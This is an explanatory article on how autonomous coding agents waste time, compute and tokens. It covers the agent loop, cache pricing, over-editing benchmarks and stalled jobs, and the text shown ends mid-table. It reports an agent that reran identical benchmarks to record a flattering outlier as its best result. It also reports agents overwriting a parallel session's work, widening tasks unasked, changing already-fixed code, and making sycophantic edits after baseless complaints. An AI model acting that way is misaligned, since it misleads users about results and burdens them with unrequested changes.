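# How Autonomous AI Agents Waste Time, Computing Power and Tokens

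## How an agent works and what its work costs

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until the model or an outside limit ends the run. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands this way, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Some of their work is useless but still takes time, uses computing power and costs money.

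An agent might launch a two-hour training job, turn to a faulty configuration file, and then launch the same job again, so that two copies compete for one graphics card. Another might start a test suite that freezes on a network request after logging "test 14 of 60", and wait all afternoon for test 15. A third, asked to correct a date format on a single line, might return a new date-handling module with its own settings file and tests.

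Documented cases are messier than these made-up ones. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) is a second-hand summary of the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic released with its model Claude Mythos 5. In one session, the model built its own screenshot tool while improving a website, although the project already had a working way to take screenshots. The existing method later did the job in a single run. In another session, the model pushed its changes over work that a parallel session had saved to the same branch of the code.

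### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request, and other coding agents work in much the same way. The harness, the software around the model, first assembles a text containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. This text, called the context, is the only information the model has besides its training. The harness sends it to the provider's servers, where the model produces either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a short structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the request and its output to the context, and sends the whole text back for the next round. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of rounds.

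Codex makes each of these requests independent of the last. The server keeps no memory of the conversation, so the harness sends the history again every time. The model's only record of a job that started ten rounds ago is therefore a few lines of text in that history. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words, by which providers measure and bill use) that one request can hold. When a long run passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which engineers call compaction. If the substitute leaves out the job's process number, the model has no record of it until a later command brings it back.

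The basic loop doesn't check whether the work is in proportion to the request. It stops when the model writes a message without a tool call or when it reaches a limit set in the harness.

### Commands, background jobs and subagents

When an agent runs a blocking command, the harness waits for the command to finish before it sends anything back to the model. No request to the model is open during the wait, so the model does no computation and cannot look at the log or reconsider the plan. If the command hangs, meaning that its process stays open but makes no progress, the next round never begins unless a timeout ends the wait. Codex's shell tool accepts a timeout in milliseconds with each command, but the tool's definition does not require one, so the model may leave it out.

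A background job avoids the wait. The harness starts the command and immediately returns an identifier, and the agent can do other things while the process runs. But the model gets no more information about the job unless it makes another tool call or the harness can send a notice. A command that the agent was waiting for can also end up running in the background after a timeout. The harness may stop waiting and return an error while the process continues, and a model that treats the error as the end of the job will start a second copy.

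An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, another agent with its own context. Several subagents can run at once, which shortens the wait, but the parent usually receives only a final report, without the commands and outputs behind it. Errors pass easily from subagent to parent. In one case from *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, the model was monitoring a software release and repeated a subagent's claim that an alert was part of the incident, although the alert had fired three and a half minutes before the release.

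### No clock

A model cannot tell ten seconds from ten hours unless the harness puts the time into the text it receives. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model can get typical durations for human tasks from its training data and a timestamp from its prompt, but it has no access to its own speed, the time that passes while it generates text, or the delays of tools and subagents. When Garikaparthi ran agents on six multi-step tasks, such as debugging a project with several files, GPT-4o gave "30 seconds" as the duration of runs that had taken ten minutes.

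GPT-4o is an old model, and six tasks is a small sample. Garikaparthi also concludes that timestamps from outside software will not be enough, but his results do not establish this, because his main recall test gave the models no timestamps and so could not show how much a clock in the context would help.

Other work finds the same gap in decisions about tools. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations with pauses between messages and found that they often relied too much or too little on earlier results. *ChronoState* (2026), which experiments with feeding elapsed time to a model through a hidden numerical channel, describes the practical problems as overuse of stale context and needless repetition of tool calls. An agent that relies on an old log line, for example, can keep waiting for a run that has already died.

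Newer models have not closed the gap. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in physical environments, includes 15 tasks with timing criteria. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing criteria on 10 of them, and Codex did so on 8 with either of two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol. Scheduling actions in a changing environment and noticing a frozen test are different skills, but both depend on checking at the right moment whether something has happened.

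### What the bill counts

Resending the history costs money, and providers bill for tokens in four categories. Fresh input is text that the model processes without storing it. A cache write is text that is also stored for later requests, and a cache read is stored text that the provider reuses. Output is everything the model generates, and it costs the most per token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) explains that this is because the model has to produce output one token at a time.

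Suppose a run lasts 40 rounds and each round adds 5,000 tokens to the context. If the harness could send each piece once, the input would come to 200,000 tokens. Because it resends the whole history, the first request holds 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000, and the fortieth 200,000. The total is

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 5,000 × 820 = 4.1 million tokens,

or about twenty times as much. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding runs. The table applies them to this example, on the further assumptions that the model writes 500 tokens a round and that the cache works perfectly.

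| Token type | Price per million | Tokens in 40 rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $4.00 | 0 | $0.00 |
| Cache write | $5.00 | 200,000 | $1.00 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | 3,900,000 | $0.78 |
| Output | $20.00 | 20,000 | $0.40 |
| Total | | 4,120,000 | $2.18 |

Without a cache, the same run would cost $16.80. Even with a cache, about 95 percent of the tokens are old text that goes through the model again.

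An agent's total input grows quadratically with the number of rounds. If each of *n* rounds adds *k* tokens, the total is *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so doubling a run from 40 rounds to 80 roughly quadruples the total, to 16.2 million tokens. Bai and colleagues, who found that coding agents use over a thousand times as many tokens as chat about code, attribute the gap to "exponential growth of input tokens", but under exponential growth every round would raise the total by the same percentage. Here the forty-first round raises it by 5 percent and the eighty-first by only 2.5 percent. Bolin correctly describes the growth in the data that Codex sends as quadratic, and adds that caching makes the provider's computation grow only linearly. The number of billed tokens still grows quadratically, although most are charged at the discounted rate. Compaction shortens the history, after which the growth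 starts again from a lower level.

The cache discount and the length of the run determine whether old text also dominates the cost in dollars. In 500 coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cache reads were the largest item in both tokens and dollars at every stage. For that model, a cache read costs a tenth of the input price, and if the context grows steadily, total spending on reads overtakes spending on writes after 26 rounds. For Opus 5.5, it costs a twentieth, so reads overtake writes only after 51 rounds, which is why writes still cost more in the table. When Bai and colleagues followed one run round by round, cache reads formed a slowly rising baseline, and the spikes came from rounds that added new material, such as a large file or test output.

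The discount also has conditions. The provider can reuse stored text only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which broke the match and made users' requests more expensive to process without changing what the model did. Stored text also expires, by default five minutes after the start of the last request that wrote or read it, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide.

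A long wait therefore costs money even though the model is doing nothing. At the end of the 40-round run, the input for a request costs about 6 cents if the cache is still live. If a command blocks the loop for six minutes, the cache expires and the provider must process and store all 200,000 tokens again for $1.00. Frequent checking is also expensive. An agent that checks a background job every 30 seconds for an hour rereads its context 120 times at 4 cents each, for a total of $4.80.

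### Four costs, and what counts as waste

Tokens are the easiest part of an agent's resource use to measure, but often not the largest. The agent's commands also take up time on processors, memory and graphics cards. The work takes elapsed time too, while a person or a later step waits for it to finish. A person then has to read the result, decide whether it is right and maintain whatever stays in the code.

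An agent's use of time, computing power and tokens can move in opposite directions. A command that hangs overnight uses no tokens. On Anthropic's hosted agents, the machine running it costs $0.08 an hour while the session is running. Anthropic does not charge for time spent waiting for the user's next message, but it does not exempt hung commands. Eight hours would cost 64 cents, and the lost time matters more than the money. The same hang on a rented cluster of graphics cards would be expensive. Subagents save elapsed time but use more tokens, since each one carries its own context. The unwanted date module from the opening might cost a few cents to generate and take an engineer an hour to review.

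An expensive run is not necessarily wasteful, because it may need every step, and even a short run can be mostly repetition. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) define token waste as content that could be removed from the record of a run without losing useful work. They count three patterns as strict waste: restating what the context already contains, fetching unchanged information again, and padding, such as announcements of what the agent is about to do. They separate these from detours, which are explorations that were reasonable when the agent tried them but proved unnecessary, like an engineer's plausible first guess about a bug. Counting detours as waste would penalise an agent for not knowing the answer in advance.

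Because of the loop, early waste uses more tokens than late waste. If an agent rereads an unchanged file of 5,000 tokens in round 10 of 40, the duplicate is read from the cache in each of the 30 remaining rounds, which adds 150,000 tokens of cache reads. The same mistake in round 40 adds no later cache reads because no rounds follow.

Zeng and colleagues' definition covers text, but the same test works for the other costs. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that preceded Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked for faster code. At the end of the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with names like "grind" and "finalgrind", that repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. Repeating a measurement can be useful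 when it reduces uncertainty about a result, but here the model was searching for a flattering number, and it left the user with a misleading record to untangle.

It is harder to judge whether extra work is useful when the work is sound but nobody asked for it, because one user might delete the date module and another might be glad to have it.

### Four views of the cause

People who study or pay for agents disagree about where the waste comes from. Some say the model has learned to do more than a request needs and to carry on when it should stop. Others blame the harness and its tools, because a model cannot react to a stalled process if the software returns nothing about it. Some critics point to parallel delegation, where agents duplicate or overwrite each other's work. Others hold the spender responsible, because a company that sets loose budgets or values speed above its bills will get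 long runs from any model. These views differ on three questions. The first is how much of the spending could be cut without loss, since a high bill is not evidence of waste if the work needed it. The second is whether agents can judge how much time and computing they use. If they cannot, telling them to be economical will achieve little, and the harness or the budget has to limit them. The third is which limits and checks work in practice, because a fault that disappears when the harness adds a clock or a process monitor was probably not caused by the model alone.

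## The view that the model is at fault: simple tasks made large

Some evidence that the model is at fault comes from a test that used no harness. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave 20 leading models a short Python function with a mistake in one line and asked each for a corrected version in a single reply. Changing that line is enough to pass all five of the function's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including code to check the inputs, convert number types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests. Among the models that passed on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

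Every model received the same text, so the differences come from the models. Newer releases were not consistently more restrained than the ones they replaced. Zhu and colleagues use the term "over-editing" for a repair that works but changes more code than necessary. Over-editing is one kind of over-engineering, which also includes adding files, options and steps that nobody requested.

### A one-line fix and an inflated one

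Suppose a website should admit people aged 18 and over, but its code turns away anyone who is exactly 18. A user asks an agent to correct the check. The repair takes one extra character:

```diff
 def can_register(age):
-    return age > 18
+    return age >= 18
```

An over-engineered answer might turn the check into a small system:

```python
# settings.py (new file)
MIN_AGE = 18
MAX_AGE = 120
STRICT_AGE_CHECK = True

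# validation.py (new file)
from settings import MAX_AGE, STRICT_AGE_CHECK

class AgeError(ValueError):
    """Raised when an age cannot be read."""

def parse_age(value):
    try:
        age = int(value)
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        if STRICT_AGE_CHECK:
            raise AgeError(f"Invalid age: {value!r}")
        return None
    return age if 0 <= age <= MAX_AGE else None

# registration.py (edited)
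from settings import MIN_AGE
from validation import parse_age

def can_register(age):
    age = parse_age(age)
    return age is not None and age >= MIN_AGE
```

Leaving out blank lines and the file labels, the two answers compare as follows.

| | Short fix | Inflated fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 1 | 18 |
| Files touched | 1 | 3 |
| New settings | 0 | 3 |
| Decisions to review | 1 | 6 |

A reviewer of the short fix only has to confirm that 18-year-olds may register. A reviewer of the inflated one also has to check an upper limit of 120, the conversion of text such as "19" into a number, a new type of error, a switch that turns strict checking off, and the split into three files. Both versions give the same answer for every whole-number age up to 120, so either one will pass ordinary tests. But the new error type could still break something if another part of the site catches only the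 error that unreadable input used to cause.

As with the unwanted date module, most of the waste comes from reviewing the extra lines, which cost less than a cent to generate at the Opus 5.5 price.

### From extra checks to extra tasks

The inflated fix adds a helper function, files and options but leaves the rest of the site unchanged. Models also rewrite working code not mentioned in the request. Zhu and colleagues collected the 530 passing repairs by five models that differed most from the smallest possible fix, and had GPT-5.5 label the changes in each, allowing several labels per repair. About 64 percent added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63 percent solved the whole problem again instead of patching the existing code. About 35 percent changed the function's return value or side effects, and 24 percent added polish such as plots or reports.

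These were the extreme cases among 8,195 passing repairs. Almost a third of the repairs were no larger than the known fix, so the same models can make small edits and often do.

Anthropic's own guide, *Prompting best practices*, states that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that the user did not request. It offers a paragraph that users can paste into their instructions to tell the model not to tidy the code around a bug fix, write helpers for one-time operations or handle errors that cannot occur. Anthropic has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, but the guide gives no figures for how often it happens.

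That passage still names only those two models, although the guide now covers releases up to Claude Fable 5.2. Separate guides for the newer models describe similar behaviour, with more emphasis on extra work than on extra code. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model can widen a task by adding steps or by using its own judgment about what the task should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a prompt to discourage unrequested tidying and refactoring at higher effort settings, which control how much the model thinks. It also reports that the model occasionally does things the user didn't request, such as drafting an email or making backup branches of the code. According to the same guide, however, Fable 5 stays in scope on spreadsheets, slides and financial analysis.

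The documentation for later releases still covers scope. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists "scope and test coverage" among the behaviours it covers, and the guide for Sonnet 5.5 deals with "initiative and scope". The summary of the Opus 5.5 guide doesn't list scope, but it includes only differences from Opus 5, so the tendency may be unchanged.

Widening the task is the hardest form to see in a code comparison, because each added piece can be sound. For example, Mythos 5 built a screenshot tool for a project that already had one. A reviewer who looked only at the new tool's code might find nothing wrong with it.

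### Measuring the surplus

To count needless changes, a researcher must know the smallest change that would have worked. Zhu and colleagues took 400 Python problems with working solutions from BigCodeBench, a public test set, and deliberately broke each solution, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". The smallest repair is to undo that damage. In half of the problems, that means editing a single token, which here is a word or symbol of Python code.

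They then counted how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the broken function to the model's version. They divided that number by the length of the longer of the two, which gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1, and subtracted the distance for the minimal repair:

excess = *d*(model's version, broken version) − *d*(minimal repair, broken version)

If a function has 100 tokens and a one-token bug, a model that replaces 20 tokens scores 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The frontier models averaged 0.195. A second metric, added cognitive complexity, measures the extra branches and nesting a reader has to follow.

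The method first appeared in April 2026 in a blog post on the site of nrehiew, whose GitHub account also hosts the paper's code. daily.dev's *Coding Models Are Doing Too Much*, a short summary of the post, describes the same set of 400 broken problems. It names GPT-5.4 as the worst offender and Claude Opus 4.6 as the most conservative model, although Anthropic singles out Opus 4.6 for overengineering. Both can be true, because the benchmark tests repairs to single short functions, with no opportunity to create files, while Anthropic's warning is about agents building things in a whole project. A good score on small repairs is therefore weak evidence that a model won't overengineer in other work.

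A high excess score often means waste, but it can also reflect a legitimate alternative fix. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, it was the one with the lower excess about 95 percent of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high scores, one annotator found needless edits in 79 and legitimate alternative fixes in 17, and could not decide on 4.

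Passing more tests does not mean making smaller edits. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting repaired 82 percent of the problems, but its excess editing was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best balance of repair rate and excess among models without extended reasoning. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* shows a similar gap in precision, the share of a model's edits that were necessary for the repair. GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76 percent of the tests, but their precision was below 45 percent even when they were explicitly told to debug minimally. Letting the models work iteratively or as agents did not improve precision much.

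Models also seem to edit unfamiliar code more. *CROCODIL* (2026), as summarised by Daniel Vaughan, tested five models on functions from Rust projects and found that they made up to 14 percent more edits to another model's code than to their own. The gap appeared in 14 of 16 pairings. One possible explanation is that some over-editing comes from models changing code to match their own usual style.

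Most benchmarks cannot detect this. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) estimate in *Edit, But Verify* that requests to modify existing code make up roughly 19 percent of real-world use of coding assistants. Among more than 150 code benchmarks, they found only two that evaluate such edits using human-written instructions and tests that run the modified code.

### Repairing bugs that no longer exist

Writing a short function in a single request is far from an agent's normal work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in full software projects, on tasks that required no change to the working code. They took 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, and applied the correct human fix to each project before giving the agent the original report. The agent could add tests, comments or documentation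 without penalty, but any change to the working code counted as a failure.

This situation is common because a report can stay open after someone has fixed the bug under another heading. Gloaguen and colleagues tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Each ran in its maker's harness, with the project's history available and everything installed. The agents made needless changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

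The harness does not seem to explain the result. GPT-5.3 Codex still changed working code in 42 percent of cases when the researchers moved it to Sorcar, an open-source harness. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) used the same design with four models and 50 runs per model. The models edited correct code in 60 to 90 percent of their runs, with GPT-5 doing so least often, at 60 percent.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. The table gives the share of runs with a needless edit.

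| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Request to edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini perform worse. Performance improved when the instruction also described leaving the code alone as an acceptable result.

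The agents' behaviour in the failed runs resembled the forms of over-engineering described above. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify the Sonnet 4.6 runs that began with the bug report alone. In 87 percent of the runs that ended in a needless edit, the agent changed code to address a problem other than the reported one. In 47 percent, it made an edit that did not change the program's behaviour, although human checkers disagreed with the classifier most often on this category. Agents looked at the project's history in 64 percent of the runs in which they correctly left the code alone, compared with 31 percent of the runs that ended in a needless edit.

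The benchmark counts a repair to a neighbouring bug as a failure, even though a maintainer might welcome it. The rates measure how often agents make edits when the task requires none, and the harm would depend on the edit.

### What users report

Individual users' accounts of newer models are mixed, and users disagree about which extra work is unwelcome. These accounts cannot be used to estimate how often a behavior occurs, because users choose their own tasks and tend to write about the memorable ones.

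Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, wanted to know why an empty text box in his software had a horizontal scrollbar. He gave Fable 5 a screenshot and told it to look through the software's dependencies, the outside packages it relies on, because he knew the model was good at this. The cause of a bug like this may lie in someone else's code, so finding it requires a wide search.

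Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* also favors a broad review, but leaves the changes to the user. It recommends telling the model to audit the user's standing instructions and report first, without fixing anything. An audit of its author's own instructions turned up a hard-coded date that had been giving every session the wrong day, and some calibration numbers that were two months old.

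Opinions on the April post were just as divided. In a Hacker News thread that pella opened, *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, one commenter found GPT-5.4 excellent at following instructions but prone to doing "a bit too much". Another asked whether the extra changes might be useful. A third said that programmers had long taught each other to tidy code as they worked but had seldom done it, and that the drawbacks were becoming apparent now that models were doing it. Willison commented that he had not seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex recently. His experience is hard to reconcile with the benchmark rates, but he may write more specific requests than a bare bug report, and his tasks are not representative of other people's.

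### Where the habit might come from

One proposed cause is that training rewards code for passing tests and attaches no cost to its length. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. With a score for correctness alone, the trained model repaired 73.5 percent of the test problems with an average excess of 0.189. They then changed the score to

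passing repair: 0.1 − excess
failing repair: −0.2

so that a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a broken one. The average excess fell to 0.050, and the share of successful repairs rose to 78.2 percent. The model's general coding ability did not suffer. Training a small add-on to the model, instead of all its weights, achieved nearly the same reduction, which suggests that restraint is closer to a preference than to a skill the model lacks.

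This is good evidence that penalizing unnecessary changes prevents many of them, at least in small models. On real bugs in Java, a language the retraining had not covered, the model changed 35 tokens on average after retraining, down from 52, but it fixed only 7 percent of the bugs in either case. The experiment does not show that rewards for passing tests caused commercial models to make unnecessary changes, since Zhu and colleagues did not train those models.

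Gloaguen and colleagues suspect a related cause. Most training tasks for coding agents contain a real bug, so a model is seldom rewarded for leaving code alone. That would explain their results, but they did not test it by training a model on tasks that need no change.

Another explanation is that models learned from the code of large companies, where layers of validation, settings and fallbacks are often justified, and now reproduce that style in small scripts. The high share of defensive checks in over-edited repairs fits this explanation, but it fits the reward explanation equally well, since extra checks rarely make a test fail. None of the studies here trained otherwise identical models with and without large-company code, which would be a proper test.

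Vague success conditions have better experimental support. *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model has to guess what the user wants wherever a request leaves something open, and that longer work brings more such gaps. In the ETH Zurich study, changing only the description of the task moved GPT-5.4 mini's rate of needless edits between 11.5 and 63.5 percent. More thinking did not have a comparable effect. The same model's rate of correctly leaving code alone rose by about four percentage points from the lowest effort setting to the highest, which is within the margin of error. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that extended reasoning made edits smaller for some models and larger for others.

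### Whether clear instructions are enough

If changing a sentence in the prompt prevents most of the needless edits, the person who wrote the prompt shares the blame. *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are* (2026) makes this argument on the grounds that a request to "fix this issue" implies that something needs fixing, and submitting no change looks like failing the task.

Zhu and colleagues' results give this view some support. When they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, average excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. It fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting tested. For GPT-5.5 at high reasoning, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

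Some excess work comes from instructions that users wrote for older models. Opus 5 checks its work without being asked, so Anthropic advises users to delete requests for a final verification step, which make the model check twice and use more tokens without improving the results. In its general guide, Anthropic also warns that prompts once meant to make models more thorough can now make them do too much. Yet the same guide includes a sample instruction telling the model to infer the most useful action and proceed when the user's intent is unclear, and a team that pastes this in is partly responsible for the unrequested changes that result.

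Newer models may need fewer instructions. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports that it removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This doesn't show whether the models do only what was asked, because a 60-line fix for a one-line bug would still get full marks on an evaluation that only checks whether the code works.

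Instructions also have limits. After Zhu and colleagues added their clause, two-thirds of the average excess remained. The models in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* had explicit instructions to edit minimally, but more than half of their edits were still unnecessary.

Instructions that stop agents from making needless edits can also stop them from making necessary ones. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 more tasks in which a weaker model had left an incorrect fix in the code, so the bug still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7 percent of cases. With the instruction that had worked best earlier, which was to fix the bug or report that it was gone, that figure rose to 81.3 percent. For GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 77.3 to 93.6 percent.

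Sonnet 4.6 left the broken code alone 70.7 percent of the time, slightly more often than it had left correct code alone (65 percent). The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agent was not simply too eager to act and often could not tell whether the work was finished. An instruction can make it act more or less often without improving that judgment.

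*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same trade-off when users complained about code that was correct. Standard agents made an unnecessary edit after 56 to 80 percent of these complaints, sometimes without saying that they agreed with the user. But under rules telling the agent to stand firm, one model left the code unchanged after 54 to 70 percent of valid bug reports in unfinished projects. In a more selective method, the agent recorded before replying which claims about its code it had tested, and could then ask the user for a concrete case that failed. This reduced unnecessary edits to between 23 and 50 percent, and the same model attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports.

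Asking an agent for evidence before it edits can use more tokens than the needless edits this is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment on real bugs, *Confident and Wrong* added an instruction to write a test before editing. Results improved by 4 to 6 percentage points on three projects but fell by 8 and 10 points on two with more complex test suites, where the extra steps used up the agent's allowance. The average run grew from 10.5 steps to 17.2. If each step adds the same amount of text, total input grows by a factor of about 2.6, because the harness resends the history at every step.

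The most direct evidence against the instruction-only view comes from agents that recognised the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. In the ETH Zurich study, Sonnet 4.6 explicitly stated that the bug was already fixed in about a quarter of the runs that ended in a needless edit. When the instruction was to reproduce the bug and then fix it, the agent acknowledged the existing fix in 79.5 percent of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5 percent. It therefore acknowledged the fix and still changed the code in at least 14 percent of runs. Adding permission to stop nearly closed that gap, with the agent acknowledging the fix in 81 percent of runs and leaving the code alone in 80.5 percent.

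Admitting a mistake does little to stop an agent from repeating it, because the admission does not carry over to a new session unless the user or the harness has saved it as a standing instruction.

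## The view that the tools are at fault: stalled runs that go unnoticed

People who blame the tools argue that agents miss hangs because the harness either gives the model no turn in which to notice them or gives it text in which a dead job looks the same as a slow one. For example, if test 15 of 60 freezes during a blocking command, the model can't act until the command ends, so the best model available waits as long as the worst. Stalled runs differ in this way from needless edits, which models can make even when they have all the information they need.

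Operating systems can report that a process is computing, sleeping or finished, but not that it is hung. A hung test is usually asleep, waiting for something that will never happen, but a healthy test waiting for a slow disk is asleep too. Telling them apart requires knowing what the process is waiting for and how long that normally takes.

### How a hang stays hidden

Some commands pause for input. A package installer may wait for confirmation, and `git commit` opens a text editor if the command includes no message. A person at a terminal could respond, but an agent's command usually has no keyboard behind it, so the outcome depends on what the harness connects instead. If the harness connects an empty source, the program immediately reads "end of input" and usually quits with an error, which the model receives in the next round. If it connects an open channel that carries no input, the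 program waits indefinitely. A blocking call returns its output only when it ends, so the model never receives the request for input. The model can prevent this by adding an option such as `--yes` to the command, but only if it anticipates the request.

Buffering can make a healthy job look dead. Programs collect their output in a block of memory, the buffer, before sending it on. When the output goes to a screen, most send each line as soon as it is complete. When it goes to a file or to another program, as it does under a harness, many wait until the buffer is full. Suppose a training script prints a 40-byte progress line every 30 seconds into a buffer of 8,192 bytes, a common size. The buffer fills after

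8,192 ÷ 40 ≈ 205 lines, or about 102 minutes.

The log is empty for the first hour and 42 minutes, just as it would be if the script had frozen on its first step. An agent that checks after half an hour and kills the job may be destroying good work. The text still in the buffer is usually lost when the process is killed, so the log doesn't show how far the run got. Buffering also makes real hangs harder to diagnose, because the last line in the log may come from long before the freeze. Python's `-u` option turns the buffer off, but somebody has to set it before the job starts.

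A program can also wait for a network reply that never comes. It gets an error if the server refuses the connection or closes it properly, but if a firewall silently drops the connection or the other machine loses power, nothing arrives, and a program without a timeout keeps waiting. The timeout is easy to omit. Python's widely used `requests` library, for example, sets none by default. The stalled request can also be the harness's own call to the model provider, in which case no instruction to the model could help, because the harness is still waiting for the model's reply.

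The opposite problem occurs when a process finishes and the harness doesn't detect it. Suppose a script starts a small web server in the background, runs some tests against it and exits. The harness reads the script's output through a pipe, a channel between two programs, and treats the closing of the pipe as the end of the command. But the server inherited the pipe from the script and still holds it open, so the harness keeps waiting after the tests are complete, until something stops the server. A harness that watched for the script's exit would have returned as soon as the script finished.

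A harness may also detect that a background job has ended but not notify the agent, which keeps waiting if it assumes the job is still running. Stopping leftover processes is also risky. In one session that Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 used `pkill`, a command that ends every process matching a pattern, and killed its own shell. It recovered in the next turn.

### A job that ran with the wrong setting

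The hardest failure to detect is a job that runs normally but produces worthless results, because nothing has stalled. The technology publisher O'Reilly ran a programmer's account of leaving an agent overnight on a rented graphics card to improve the training script of a small language model. The setup came from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent may edit one file. After each edit, it trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts unseen text. It keeps the change if the score beats the current best and otherwise reverts it.

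By morning the agent had run 40 experiments. It kept nine and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. It had improved the score by 5.9 percent and cut memory use from 44 to 17 gigabytes. But experiments 30 to 38 had produced nothing worth keeping, and the programmer went through the logs to find out why. A linter, a program that checks and tidies code, was running on the rented machine. Each time the agent saved the file, the linter changed one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3. These rates control how much the model changes at each training step. The agent was therefore training with a different setting from the one it recorded. The change caused no crash or error message, and the scores were plausible.

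The programmer blames the environment rather than the agent, arguing that the agent compared versions of the file in Git, the version-control system, and had no way to see what the file contained at run time. The agent's reliance on Git is understandable, since the loop included no check on the running file and no result looked wrong enough to prompt one. But the agent could have found out what the file contained. If the linter changed the file after the agent had committed its version, Git would have listed the file as modified. If the linter changed it before, the commit itself would have contained 0.3. The agent could also have printed the learning rate at the start of each run. The programmer's remedy is a three-line file check before every experiment, which the agent could have written itself.

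The size of the loss is also uncertain. The programmer estimates it at roughly four hours of computing, but 40 experiments of five minutes take only three hours and 20 minutes of training. Unless loading and evaluation added a lot to each experiment, four hours would cover the whole night, including the experiments that produced the improvement. Some of the affected runs were still useful, since two experiments that both ran at 0.3 can be compared with each other. The damage was to experiments that tried to tune that learning rate, to comparisons with a best score set before the linter interfered, and to the record of which settings produced which result. The plateau may also have had another cause, since easy improvements run out in any such search.

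An earlier problem the same programmer had is clearer evidence against the tools. Most of a set of 15 custom skills, which are reusable instructions for Claude Code, failed when background agents used them. Some lacked permission to use a tool and failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't respond to the problem.

### What the bug reports show

Individual accounts cannot show how common these faults are. The largest count comes from *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, a study by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) for the software engineering conference FSE. They collected 6,051 bugs that users had reported on GitHub for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and that were closed by 12 December 2025. After they removed duplicates, obsolete versions, test entries and user mistakes, 3,864 remained, of which 2,343 concerned Claude Code, 1,192 Codex and 329 Gemini CLI. Two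 researchers judged each report independently, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The team then read 200 reports per tool to build a set of categories and used it to label the rest. They labeled each bug by type, root cause, symptom and location in one of six parts of the software. Command execution and monitoring, the part that runs the model's commands and supervises them, accounted for 963 bugs, or 25 percent. The share was 28 percent in Codex, 24 percent in Claude Code and 21 percent in Gemini CLI. Only tool orchestration, which checks the model's tool calls and passes them to the right program, accounted for more bugs, at 37.6 percent.

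Command execution accounts for a quarter of the bugs, but the category also covers sandboxes, build systems and many other things that can fail with a clear error, so that figure does not show how many bugs involved hangs. The categories closest to the mechanisms above are smaller.

| Category | Label | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command hangs or exceeds its expected time | Symptom | 216 | 5.6% |
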